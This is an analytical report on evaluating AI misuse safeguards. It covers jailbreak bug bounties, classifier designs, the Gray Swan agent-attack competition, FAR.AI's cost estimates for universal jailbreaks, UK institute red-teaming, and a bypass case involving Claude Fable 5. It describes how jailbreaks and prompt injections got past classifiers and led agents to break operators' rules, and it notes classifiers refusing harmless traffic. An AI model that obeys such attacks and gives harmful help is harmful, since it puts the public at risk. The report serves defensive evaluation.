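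With ten steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But the attacker gets a partial answer to each of the other steps. If half of those partial answers were good enough, the chance of getting through all ten steps would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. The protection depends heavily on how useful a partial answer is, which the bounty did not measure. An attacker might also fill the gaps from a textbook or another company's model. Sharma and colleagues present their model as an illustration, not an estimate of risk.

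One report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but the participant had benefited from a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a success, because the classifier had worked correctly. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but it would be a mistake in a claim about a deployed control, because the user still received the extra text.

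Grading problems may have biased the result in both directions. Many of the best reports scored well because their answers were very long and touched on many of the expected details without being of much use, so the nine reports in the table probably overstate the harm. But participants earned their money once an answer reached half the detail of the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve an attack further.

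### The January 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first retested the older design, with its threshold set to keep false alarms low enough for real use. Participants now had eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack "high-risk" if it answers more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and universal if it answers all eight. They found a structural weakness in the older design: its output classifier judged each answer without the question as context. They replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which processes the question and answer together.

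The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so its developers built two systems that need less. In the two-stage version, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. In the production version, a probe does the screening with almost no extra compute. The probe is a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity as the model writes.

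| System | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks | Universal attacks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the production version. The one high-risk attack they found took 30 hours to find. The maximum reward had risen to $35,000, with extra money for more detailed answers. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

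The older design does much worse here than the 2025 bounty suggested. With the threshold set for practical use, participants found four universal attacks and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The version that had refused 44% of traffic did well at least partly because of those refusals.

The production version has the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but one success is too few to rank it confidently. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage version, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none nearly half the time. If it were as easy to break as the older design, the average would be 3.7, and the chance of one or none would be about 12%. These calculations assume every query is equally likely to succeed, so they understate the role of luck if a few skilled people find most of the attacks.

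The comparison with the two-stage version matters because that system's record of zero universal attacks covers only the bounty. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The published tests of the production version do not rule out that the same kind of attacker would beat it too.

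The result again depends on the definition of "universal". The production version's one high-risk attack got answers to more than five questions but not all eight, so it got six or seven. If it got seven, it would have passed FAR.AI's bar of three quarters, and the headline result would have been one universal jailbreak instead of none.

### What the hours describe

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the automated attack mentioned earlier had defeated safeguards that had survived thousands of hours of human testing. The only feedback the attack receives is whether the system blocked each input.

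The number of hours a control survives therefore depends on the testers as well as the control. The institute's researchers had months to develop their attack, and they had accounts exempt from bans when testing OpenAI's classifier. The institute acknowledges that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with less time and smaller query budgets. The result leaves open whether the classifiers stop such attackers, but it refutes the broader claim that hardly anyone could get through, which readers tend to infer from a phrase like "thousands of hours".

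A total also doesn't show how the testers divided the time. The 4,720 hours in the first bounty average about 26 per active participant. In the later tests, the only universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. If an attack takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, 200 people who each give up after 25 hours may never find it, even though they spend 5,000 hours in total.

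Counts of messages can mislead in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the bounty's messages to a model with no safety training, and only about 16% produced answers that would have passed. Most would have failed even without a control, probably because participants had altered the questions so much to get them past the classifiers. A developer that reports how many attacks its control stopped should subtract the ones that would have failed anyway.

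A useful report of a human test would give the number of active testers, the longest time any of them spent, their experience and pay, what they knew, and whether they risked a ban. Anthropic published most of this for its first bounty, so outsiders can see the limits of the result.

### A crowd attacks 22 models

A public competition lets anyone take part, not just selected testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their operators' rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings and ran on 22 models, whose names the contestants could not see. Prizes totaled $171,800.

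Contestants succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts. The reported average is 12.7% because it counts user sessions instead of attempts. The rate is 100% when counted by target behaviour, since contestants repeatedly got every model to break the rules in every way the organisers had specified. Prompt injections hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

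A crowd of attackers is good at showing that weaknesses exist and how widely models share them. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The attacks worked on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, with one attempt per behaviour. With ten attempts, they worked on nearly all behaviours for most models. One attack text, with only the requested task changed, worked on 58% of behaviours for one of Google's smaller models and 33% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

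The success rates are less useful for comparing the models. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its rate, presumably because contestants had already practised for weeks. The prizes partly rewarded the number of successful breaks, so contestants had reason to repeat whatever worked and avoid the hardest targets. The competition also did not measure how much time or money a break took, so a model that contestants broke in 2% of sessions might take a specialist ten minutes or two days to break.

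Crowds are also a poor test of the most dangerous requests, because organisers can't hand out questions whose answers would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic limited even its invited participants to questions it considered safe to share. Yet Sharma and colleagues advise testers to choose questions that a real attacker would need answered, because difficulty varied so much among their ten questions. Only four reports passed on the hardest, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. Government institutes and small vetted teams are better placed to test the most dangerous questions.

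### FAR.AI's price for a break

If every model eventually breaks, a buyer needs to know how much effort a break takes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which reports FAR.AI's July 2026 tests described earlier, also estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by trying random combinations from the team's toolkit of known techniques. A combination counts as universal if it passes the 75% bar in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks). One experienced red-teamer chose all the expert combinations.

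| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The price is roughly the number of combinations an attacker must try multiplied by the cost of each attempt. With 63 successes in 1,000, an attacker targeting Grok 4.5 needs about 16 attempts on average, at a little under $4 each. An attacker targeting Gemini 3.1 Pro needs about 56, at $5 each. FAR.AI's own calculation also corrects for combinations that duplicate each other. For cyberattacks alone, the price for Grok 4.5 was $24.

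Nobody found a universal jailbreak for those two models, so the $14,000 is FAR.AI's estimate of the least that finding one would probably cost, if one exists. That lower limit depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If it had tried ten times as many without success, the limit would have been about ten times higher for the same models.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the prices as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not of what anyone would pay for it. All four prices are based on an attacker with little skill who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, pays for ordinary API access and picks combinations at random, without learning from the model's replies. With the red-teamer's judgement, the average number of attempts falls to between one and two for Grok 4.5 and to about two for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues found that the expert mostly exploited the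 same weak points as the random search, but far more efficiently.

They left out attacks that adapt to the target, because running these on every request would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The omission therefore matters most for the two models that withstood the attacks they did run.

The grader may also have missed some successful attacks. In a check against human labels on 600 answers, it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on every request would score 76%, barely above the 75% bar. In biology, where the grader missed 33% of successful attacks, the same attack would score 67% and not count. The misses are probably concentrated in certain attacks, since the grader counted ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.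 Still, a count of zero at this bar doesn't rule out attacks that worked on most requests.

FAR.AI says it will add models as developers release them, but no results appear to be public yet for any model newer than those of July 2026. The prices for models already listed will also go out of date, because providers change their filters and attackers publish new techniques.

### Expert hours at the UK institute

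In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute measures how hard a system's safeguards are to break by how long its expert red-teamers needed to develop a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak reliably extracts forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The red-teamers had found one for every system they had tested.

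For two leading models released six months apart, the time testers needed to get past the safeguards on biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. A publicly known weakness was enough to break the earlier model, but testers needed a new attack for the later one. This is good evidence that the later model's safeguards were better, because the testers had presumably become more skilled in the meantime and would otherwise have been faster. But each figure comes from one successful effort, and another team might have needed half or twice as long.

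The improvement was much greater for some kinds of request than for others. Davies reported that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a company that quotes a figure in hours has to say which requests it covers. The institute attributes such differences in time mainly to how much work a developer puts into its defences, and found hardly any relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

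The measure assumes an attacker who breaks safeguards for a living. The institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack. The hours also exclude the attacker's earlier years of practice, and they don't measure how long someone would need to copy the attack after its inventor posted it online.

Dollar prices and expert hours can lead to different conclusions about the same model. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. According to The Decoder, the UK institute's experts had developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried from OpenAI's list. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, which may explain part of the difference, though the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The attackers also differed, since FAR.AI's toolkit applied a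 fixed set of known techniques, while the institute's experts could study each failure and try something new.

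## Evidence from deployed systems and from practitioners

In the tests described so far, people attacked controls for research, for prizes or as a job. Criminals have other aims and no reason to tell anyone when an attack succeeds, so most of what is known about them comes from the companies they attack. Those companies' records can help correct a threat model because they show which methods attackers use and how much access attackers have, but the records are much weaker evidence that a control works.

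### Phishing pages and a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides about the work, Apruzzese says that the team found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

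They then obtained records from a security company's phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate a trusted website, such as a bank's, to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to score how likely a page is to be phishing, and a human analyst looks at the page if the score is uncertain. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave 9,174 of them uncertain scores. Two of the researchers inspected these by eye until they had found 100 that somebody might have altered to fool the detector, which took 4,600 pages.

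The 100 pages had simple, visible alterations. The logo was blurry on 23 and missing from 13. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades against software that reads text in images. The attackers probably had little feedback, because they could learn the detector's verdict only by subscribing to the company's product and waiting for their page to appear on its blocklist.

Removing a logo changes far more of an image than the norm bounds in research papers allow. A detector could resist every small change to the pixels and still give an uncertain result on pages altered this way.

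The records do not rule out that some real attackers compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that only the attacker could say for certain how a page was made, and a reviewer may miss very small changes. More seriously, the sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. A page that fooled the detector completely was confidently scored as harmless and never reached an analyst, so the study was least able to find the most successful attacks.

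### What an attack costs outside the laboratory

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the attackers' choice of methods by cost. They cite Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common costs a criminal more than computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why he should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past detection.

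Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five included experiments on a real system, and 27% did not mention costs.

Facebook's protection against spam shows how a real system can differ from a classifier tested alone. Someone who posts a forbidden image has to get past four layers:

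- checks for automated activity
- checks on whether the account is fake or stolen
- checks for unusual behaviour
- classifiers that examine the content

Most research papers on evading a spam detector model only the last layer of defense. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait before acting, and it may respond differently to the same post another time. Even if Facebook doesn't block a suspicious account, it may set a lower limit on the account's activity.

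The chat assistant's block notice gives an attacker clearer feedback than this. However, the description of Facebook's layers doesn't establish how much spam gets through them, and the phishing detector also had several components.

Query counts can also be a misleading measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, to get them past seven detectors. The detectors returned scores, and teams could send unlimited queries, but ties went to the team that had used the fewest. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

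The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but when they saw that the leader had needed only a few hundred, they relied on expert knowledge of web pages instead. The fourth team apparently automated its attack and used little human effort. If a company limits an attacker to 1,000 queries, it excludes the automated team but none of the three entrants who used skill and time in place of queries.

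*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues from such evidence that defences against gradient attacks are not worth using in systems that detect network intrusions, since outsiders cannot see the model's gradients and the systems are not built to take their queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues, however, that an attacker without gradients could make random changes, keep the best one and repeat. If attackers work this way, a gradient attack is a faster version of the same search, so testers can use it to find weaknesses that a patient attacker might find without gradients.

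Which argument matters more depends on the harm. A company fighting spam can spend its money on stopping the methods spammers use now, and adjust when those methods change. A company trying to keep its AI system from helping people make chemical weapons may not get the chance to adjust.

### How much access companies give to outsiders

In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about the access that researchers assume attackers have. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data answered an anonymous 43-question questionnaire. The questions included whether outsiders could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. About half of the respondents had models in production, and about three quarters worked for companies headquartered in Europe or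 North America.

White-box attacks on a finished model were possible in 4.1% of cases, or about 11 respondents. These attacks required an outsider to have access to the model itself and be able to submit inputs. The share rose to 34.6% when Grosse and colleagues dropped the requirement of access to the model. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders only submit inputs and see outputs. Another 25.1% of respondents gave outsiders no access.

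Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that companies allowed with the minimum that published black-box attacks on image classifiers needed.

| Queries an outsider may send | Share of respondents | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
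| No limit | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Most attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and hardly any company set a query limit in that range. An attack that takes 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the respondents' systems, and one that takes 100 against about 29%. An attack that takes only a handful could reach up to another 15.5%. Attackers would therefore gain little from reducing the number of queries within the 100 to 1,000 range, which researchers have studied most, and much more from getting it well below 100.

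These percentages count respondents, not users or possible victims. A chat assistant used by millions of people would count once, as would a small company's internal forecasting tool. Respondents also reported only the access they knew about, so a leaked model or a forgotten interface would not appear. Grosse and colleagues say the real threat level may be higher and that companies' use of AI will change.

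They also advise against basing a security assessment on a query limit that is easy to change. Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders measurably less access, which suggests that companies set access for other reasons, perhaps commercial ones. A low figure for white-box access is therefore not evidence that companies have deliberately protected their models.

For a particular control, the system's position in the table matters more than the average. A test with black-box access and a realistic limit on messages closely matches what the chat assistant's users can do. A company that has never let outsiders query its model might reasonably start with attacks prepared on other models.

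### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

Many research papers describe stickers that stop a car from recognising a traffic sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. This result shows that a commercial system can fail, but not how often others will.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published sticker attacks on four cars of model year 2023 or 2024 from best-selling brands in the United States. They developed the stickers on two publicly available models and never queried the cars' own systems. Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, including one that could recognise both. The three attacks, two models and five combinations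 of car and sign made 30 set-ups, and the researchers drove each one three times. Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs every time.

Two of the 30 set-ups succeeded on all three runs and the other 28 never succeeded, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when their attacks were used on models other than the one used to develop them.

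The laboratory figures were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle. The attack with the lowest, 18.9%, succeeded on all three runs in one set-up. Both successful set-ups involved stop signs and the same car, so the low average success rate understated that car's vulnerability, although neither attack worked on its recognition of speed limits.

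Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory for signs was one reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A sticker can hide a sign from such a car only if it works at every moment when the car might recognise the sign.

Suppose a car remembers any sign it recognises. It has ten independent chances to recognise a particular sign, and a sticker defeats each with probability 90%. A laboratory test that averages over camera images would measure a 90% success rate for the attack, but the chance that the sticker hides the sign all ten times is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the sticker works half the time at each chance, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. That attacker needs to succeed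 only once, so a 10% chance at each of ten moments gives a 65% chance overall.

When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. The earlier rates measured how often the model made errors, but a driver is affected only if the car as a whole misses the sign.

However, memory doesn't explain all the results. The one car without it withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed had a memory. Differences between the public models and the cars' own models probably also affected the results.

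The 28 failed set-ups also don't show that these attacks can't work. Even if the runs were independent, three failures in three runs exclude only success rates above about 63% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers did all the runs on a rooftop car park in sunshine at five miles an hour, and did not adapt the stickers to the cars. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate includes all the sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

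### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported bypass led the US government to restrict a model that was already in public use. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers meant to block the most dangerous kinds of help.

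According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American and British government testers, outside organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at the launch that it expected narrower bypasses and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

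On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

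Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. In its first statement, Anthropic had described only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It had also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the only evidence so far was verbal.

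Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. If another model gives the same help without a bypass, an attacker gains nothing by breaking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic added that if governments applied this recall standard to everyone, developers could hardly release any new models.

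This argument is strong for the reported results. It is weaker as a defence of the control, because Fable 5's underlying model can do things that the other models cannot. The other models matched the outputs in one report, but that does not show what the same technique would have produced from Fable 5 on harder software. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos 5, but the public evidence for that is Anthropic's own account.

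The dispute also depends on what the control was supposed to prevent. In a description published after the relaunch, Anthropic says it does not try to block all searches for vulnerabilities, since defenders need them. It wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find. As a safety margin, the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic placed the reported bypass within that margin. But the same description lists exploit development among the activities Anthropic expects to block. By that standard, the one demonstration looks like a failure of the control, even if it gave an attacker nothing new.

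The two sides can disagree about H, the harmful outcome in the example claim for the chat assistant. If H is "the model produces exploit code", one demonstration counts against the control. If H is "an attacker gets help that no other available model provides", the Amazon report contains no known instance of it. A developer that chooses the second definition has to keep checking what other models can do, and has to test the bypass on tasks where its own model is better.

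Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

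The 99% figure covers only a known attack. As the tests of Gemini showed, such a figure is a poor guide to how well the new classifier will block a version of the attack adapted to it. CAISI's retest could be better evidence, but a one-line verdict leaves out the number of attempts, the testers' access and the rate of false alarms.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, a blocked user may still get the help described in the Amazon report. This fits the aim of withholding only what is special about Fable 5, but the number of blocked requests therefore doesn't measure how much harmful help the system prevents.

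On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that access would begin returning on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, according to a BBC report cited in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

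Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It opened a programme for researchers to report suspected bypasses, and began working with other companies on a scale to rate the severity of bypasses. FAR.AI's tests that July, described earlier, found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 either. That result is compatible with the Amazon report, since a control can have many narrow weaknesses without a universal one.

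### Attacks that nobody sees or reports

A company can count only the successful attacks that it notices. Suppose the chat assistant's monitoring catches one successful jailbreak in 20. If 58 people have succeeded, there is about a 5% chance that the company has noticed none of them (0.95^58). A record with no known successful attacks is therefore informative only if the company knows how good its monitoring is. To estimate this, its red team can carry out successful attacks from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the staff who watch for misuse, and count how many the staff catch.

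Monitoring also requires records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says this policy has caused real problems with customers. A company that deletes conversations immediately will find fewer of the attacks that occur.

Outsiders see even less, because the people who hold the records decide what to publish. The security company in the phishing study is anonymous. Wang and colleagues withheld the names of the cars they tested, partly by agreement with the manufacturers. The fullest account of the Fable 5 case comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. They may all have good reasons, but a customer can't find out which car ignored the stop sign or check Anthropic's comparison against the original report.

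Attackers who have not yet tried leave no record, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out stronger attackers in future. Predictions about them can also be wrong. In 2020 the research company Gartner forecast that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence of anything close to that.

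For rare and severe harms, a company may have hardly any attempts to learn from. If ten capable people have tried and failed to get the chat assistant's help with a chemical weapon, the limit of 26% given earlier for ten independent trials still applies. To use that limit, the company would have to know that there were ten, that they were capable, and that none had succeeded unnoticed.

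## From test results to a claim about a deployed control

A company that says its control is strong enough has to say what kind of attacker it means. Laboratories that certify security products such as smartcards decide this before testing, and score attacks by how hard they are to carry out.

### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

Many of these laboratories work under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Its manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), describes attackers by their attack potential, which can be basic, enhanced-basic, moderate or high. The international standard ISO/IEC 18045 has the same content, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024).

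The developer first states which level of attacker the product should resist. The evaluator then looks for weaknesses and, where one seems exploitable, adds up points for five things the attack requires: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to the product (the "window of opportunity") and equipment. The product fails if an attacker at the stated level could carry out the attack. If only a stronger attacker could, the evaluator reports a "residual" weakness and the product can still pass. A product certified against attackers with moderate potential may therefore have a known weakness that an attacker with high potential could exploit.

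Suppose a machine-learning specialist and a chemist spend seven months looking for a universal jailbreak for the chat assistant. They use ordinary accounts, published information and their own laptops. They find one and post it online, and a stranger with no special skills gets it working in three days. The table scores both attacks. The ranges for the first four factors come from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association that sets standards for secure devices.

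| Factor | Range of points | The two specialists | The stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 19 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | 8 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 to 48 | 27 | 1 |

The same jailbreak scores 27 for the people who found it and 1 for someone who read their post. Equipment doesn't explain the difference, since everyone used an ordinary computer. The company could pass an evaluation in March and be vulnerable to beginners in April without changing anything. When Common Criteria evaluators build on an earlier certificate, they allow for this by re-examining old weaknesses that new technology has made much easier to exploit.

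The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from using it. Under GlobalPlatform's ranges for smartcards, the specialists would score 13 for finding the jailbreak (6 for time and 7 for expertise), while someone who could get it working within a day would score only 3 for using it. The smartcard rules add the two scores because a complete attack includes both phases. For a jailbreak that anyone can copy, the company should keep the scores separate, since only the first attacker has to find it.

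The company should also be wary of points that come from secrecy. An attack that needs critical knowledge of the product scores 11 for that factor alone. If the control reaches the required level only because of those points, it will fall below it when a former employee reveals that knowledge. Points for the window of opportunity are safer if they come from something the company enforces, such as closing accounts.

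Evaluators at the highest level receive the product's design and implementation, but they score an attack by what an outsider would need. If a company's red team has more access than its users, the company can likewise work out how much time, skill and access an ordinary user would need to exploit each weakness the team finds.

Motivation helps determine which level of attacker to expect, although it earns no points of its own in this scoring. Common Criteria says that a highly motivated attacker will probably acquire enough expertise and resources, while a skilled attacker with little interest in the target may not try. For a control on chemical weapons, the company has to plan for highly motivated attackers.

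The manual warns that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. They would certainly need adjusting for language models, because a month of work by hand and a month of automated attacks may differ by millions of messages yet get the same points for time. The scores are useful for describing an attacker consistently, but they don't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do.

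### The least a test should include

The company's red team must use at least as much access as real attackers will have. The table gives the minimum access for four common ways of deploying a model, based on what attackers can do in each.

| Deployment | Least access for the testers | Least effort |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The weights, with freedom to remove outside filters and retrain the model | Specialists with enough computing power to retrain it, and no query limit |
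| API | Everything the interface accepts and returns, including scores, standing instructions and the opening of the model's answer if users can set them | Automated attacks tuned to the control, up to the limit the provider enforces, as well as skilled people |
| Chat product | Ordinary accounts, a description of the control, and freedom to start new chats | Skilled people working for weeks with whole conversations, with blocked messages and lost accounts counted |
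| Agent that reads outside content | Control of any outside text the agent may read, and an account for practice if the public can get one | Planted text tuned to this agent, tried on tasks not used for tuning, with results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts |

If the company sells the same assistant in several forms, each form needs its own test. A good result for the chat product does not cover an API that returns scores. A jailbreak found through the API may also work in the chat product, so the testers should try it there.

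The chat row lists conversations because a single refusal is weak evidence of how a model will respond to the tenth attempt. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests. For an agent, testers also need to repeat the attack across users, because an attacker can plant the same text where thousands of agents will read it.

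Models released with open weights need the most demanding test because the developer can't correct a mistake after release. The developer can't cut off someone who runs the model on their own computer or force them to install an update. If a little retraining removes the refusals, the developer can't claim that they stop determined misusers, however well the model resisted jailbreaks.

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes two other arguments for a model's safety. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable risk even without safeguards, or that society has prepared for the misuse, for instance by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. These arguments might work for a model with open weights, but they can't be supported with evidence about refusals.

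### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

Testing is the third of five steps in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The first is to state a requirement for the safeguards, which is different from a rule for users. For example, if a company's usage policy forbids users from seeking help with chemical weapons, the corresponding requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from getting such help. AISI advises the company to add which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. The example claim for the chat assistant includes much of the same information.

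The company next lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusal training and the output classifier, apply to people who already have access to the assistant. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective, for example through a bounty programme that pays for new jailbreaks. The plan does not cover protecting the model from theft, which the company has to address separately.

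Then the company collects evidence. AISI accepts red-team results, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess the company's own. Red teams may attack individual safeguards or the whole system. The company needs at least some tests of the whole system, because the software that connects the safeguards can fail too, as the bug in Anthropic's first bounty showed.

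The fourth step is to plan repeat tests, since a control that was strong enough at launch may not stay that way. Finally, the company decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the requirement it began with. The institute sees value in sending the justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

These steps make it harder to leave out an inconvenient part of the argument, but they don't include a pass mark. Two companies could follow all five with the same results and reach opposite decisions, if one accepted a control that took 30 hours of expert work to break and the other wanted 300.

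### A safety case for a chat assistant

To decide whether 30 hours is enough, the company needs to know how many people would give up before then. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from misuse above a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money.

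The safety case is about novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts must first establish that helping novices along one route to harm is the only way the assistant could push the risk above T. If the assistant could also help a trained chemist, or help novices along another route, the case would not cover that risk.

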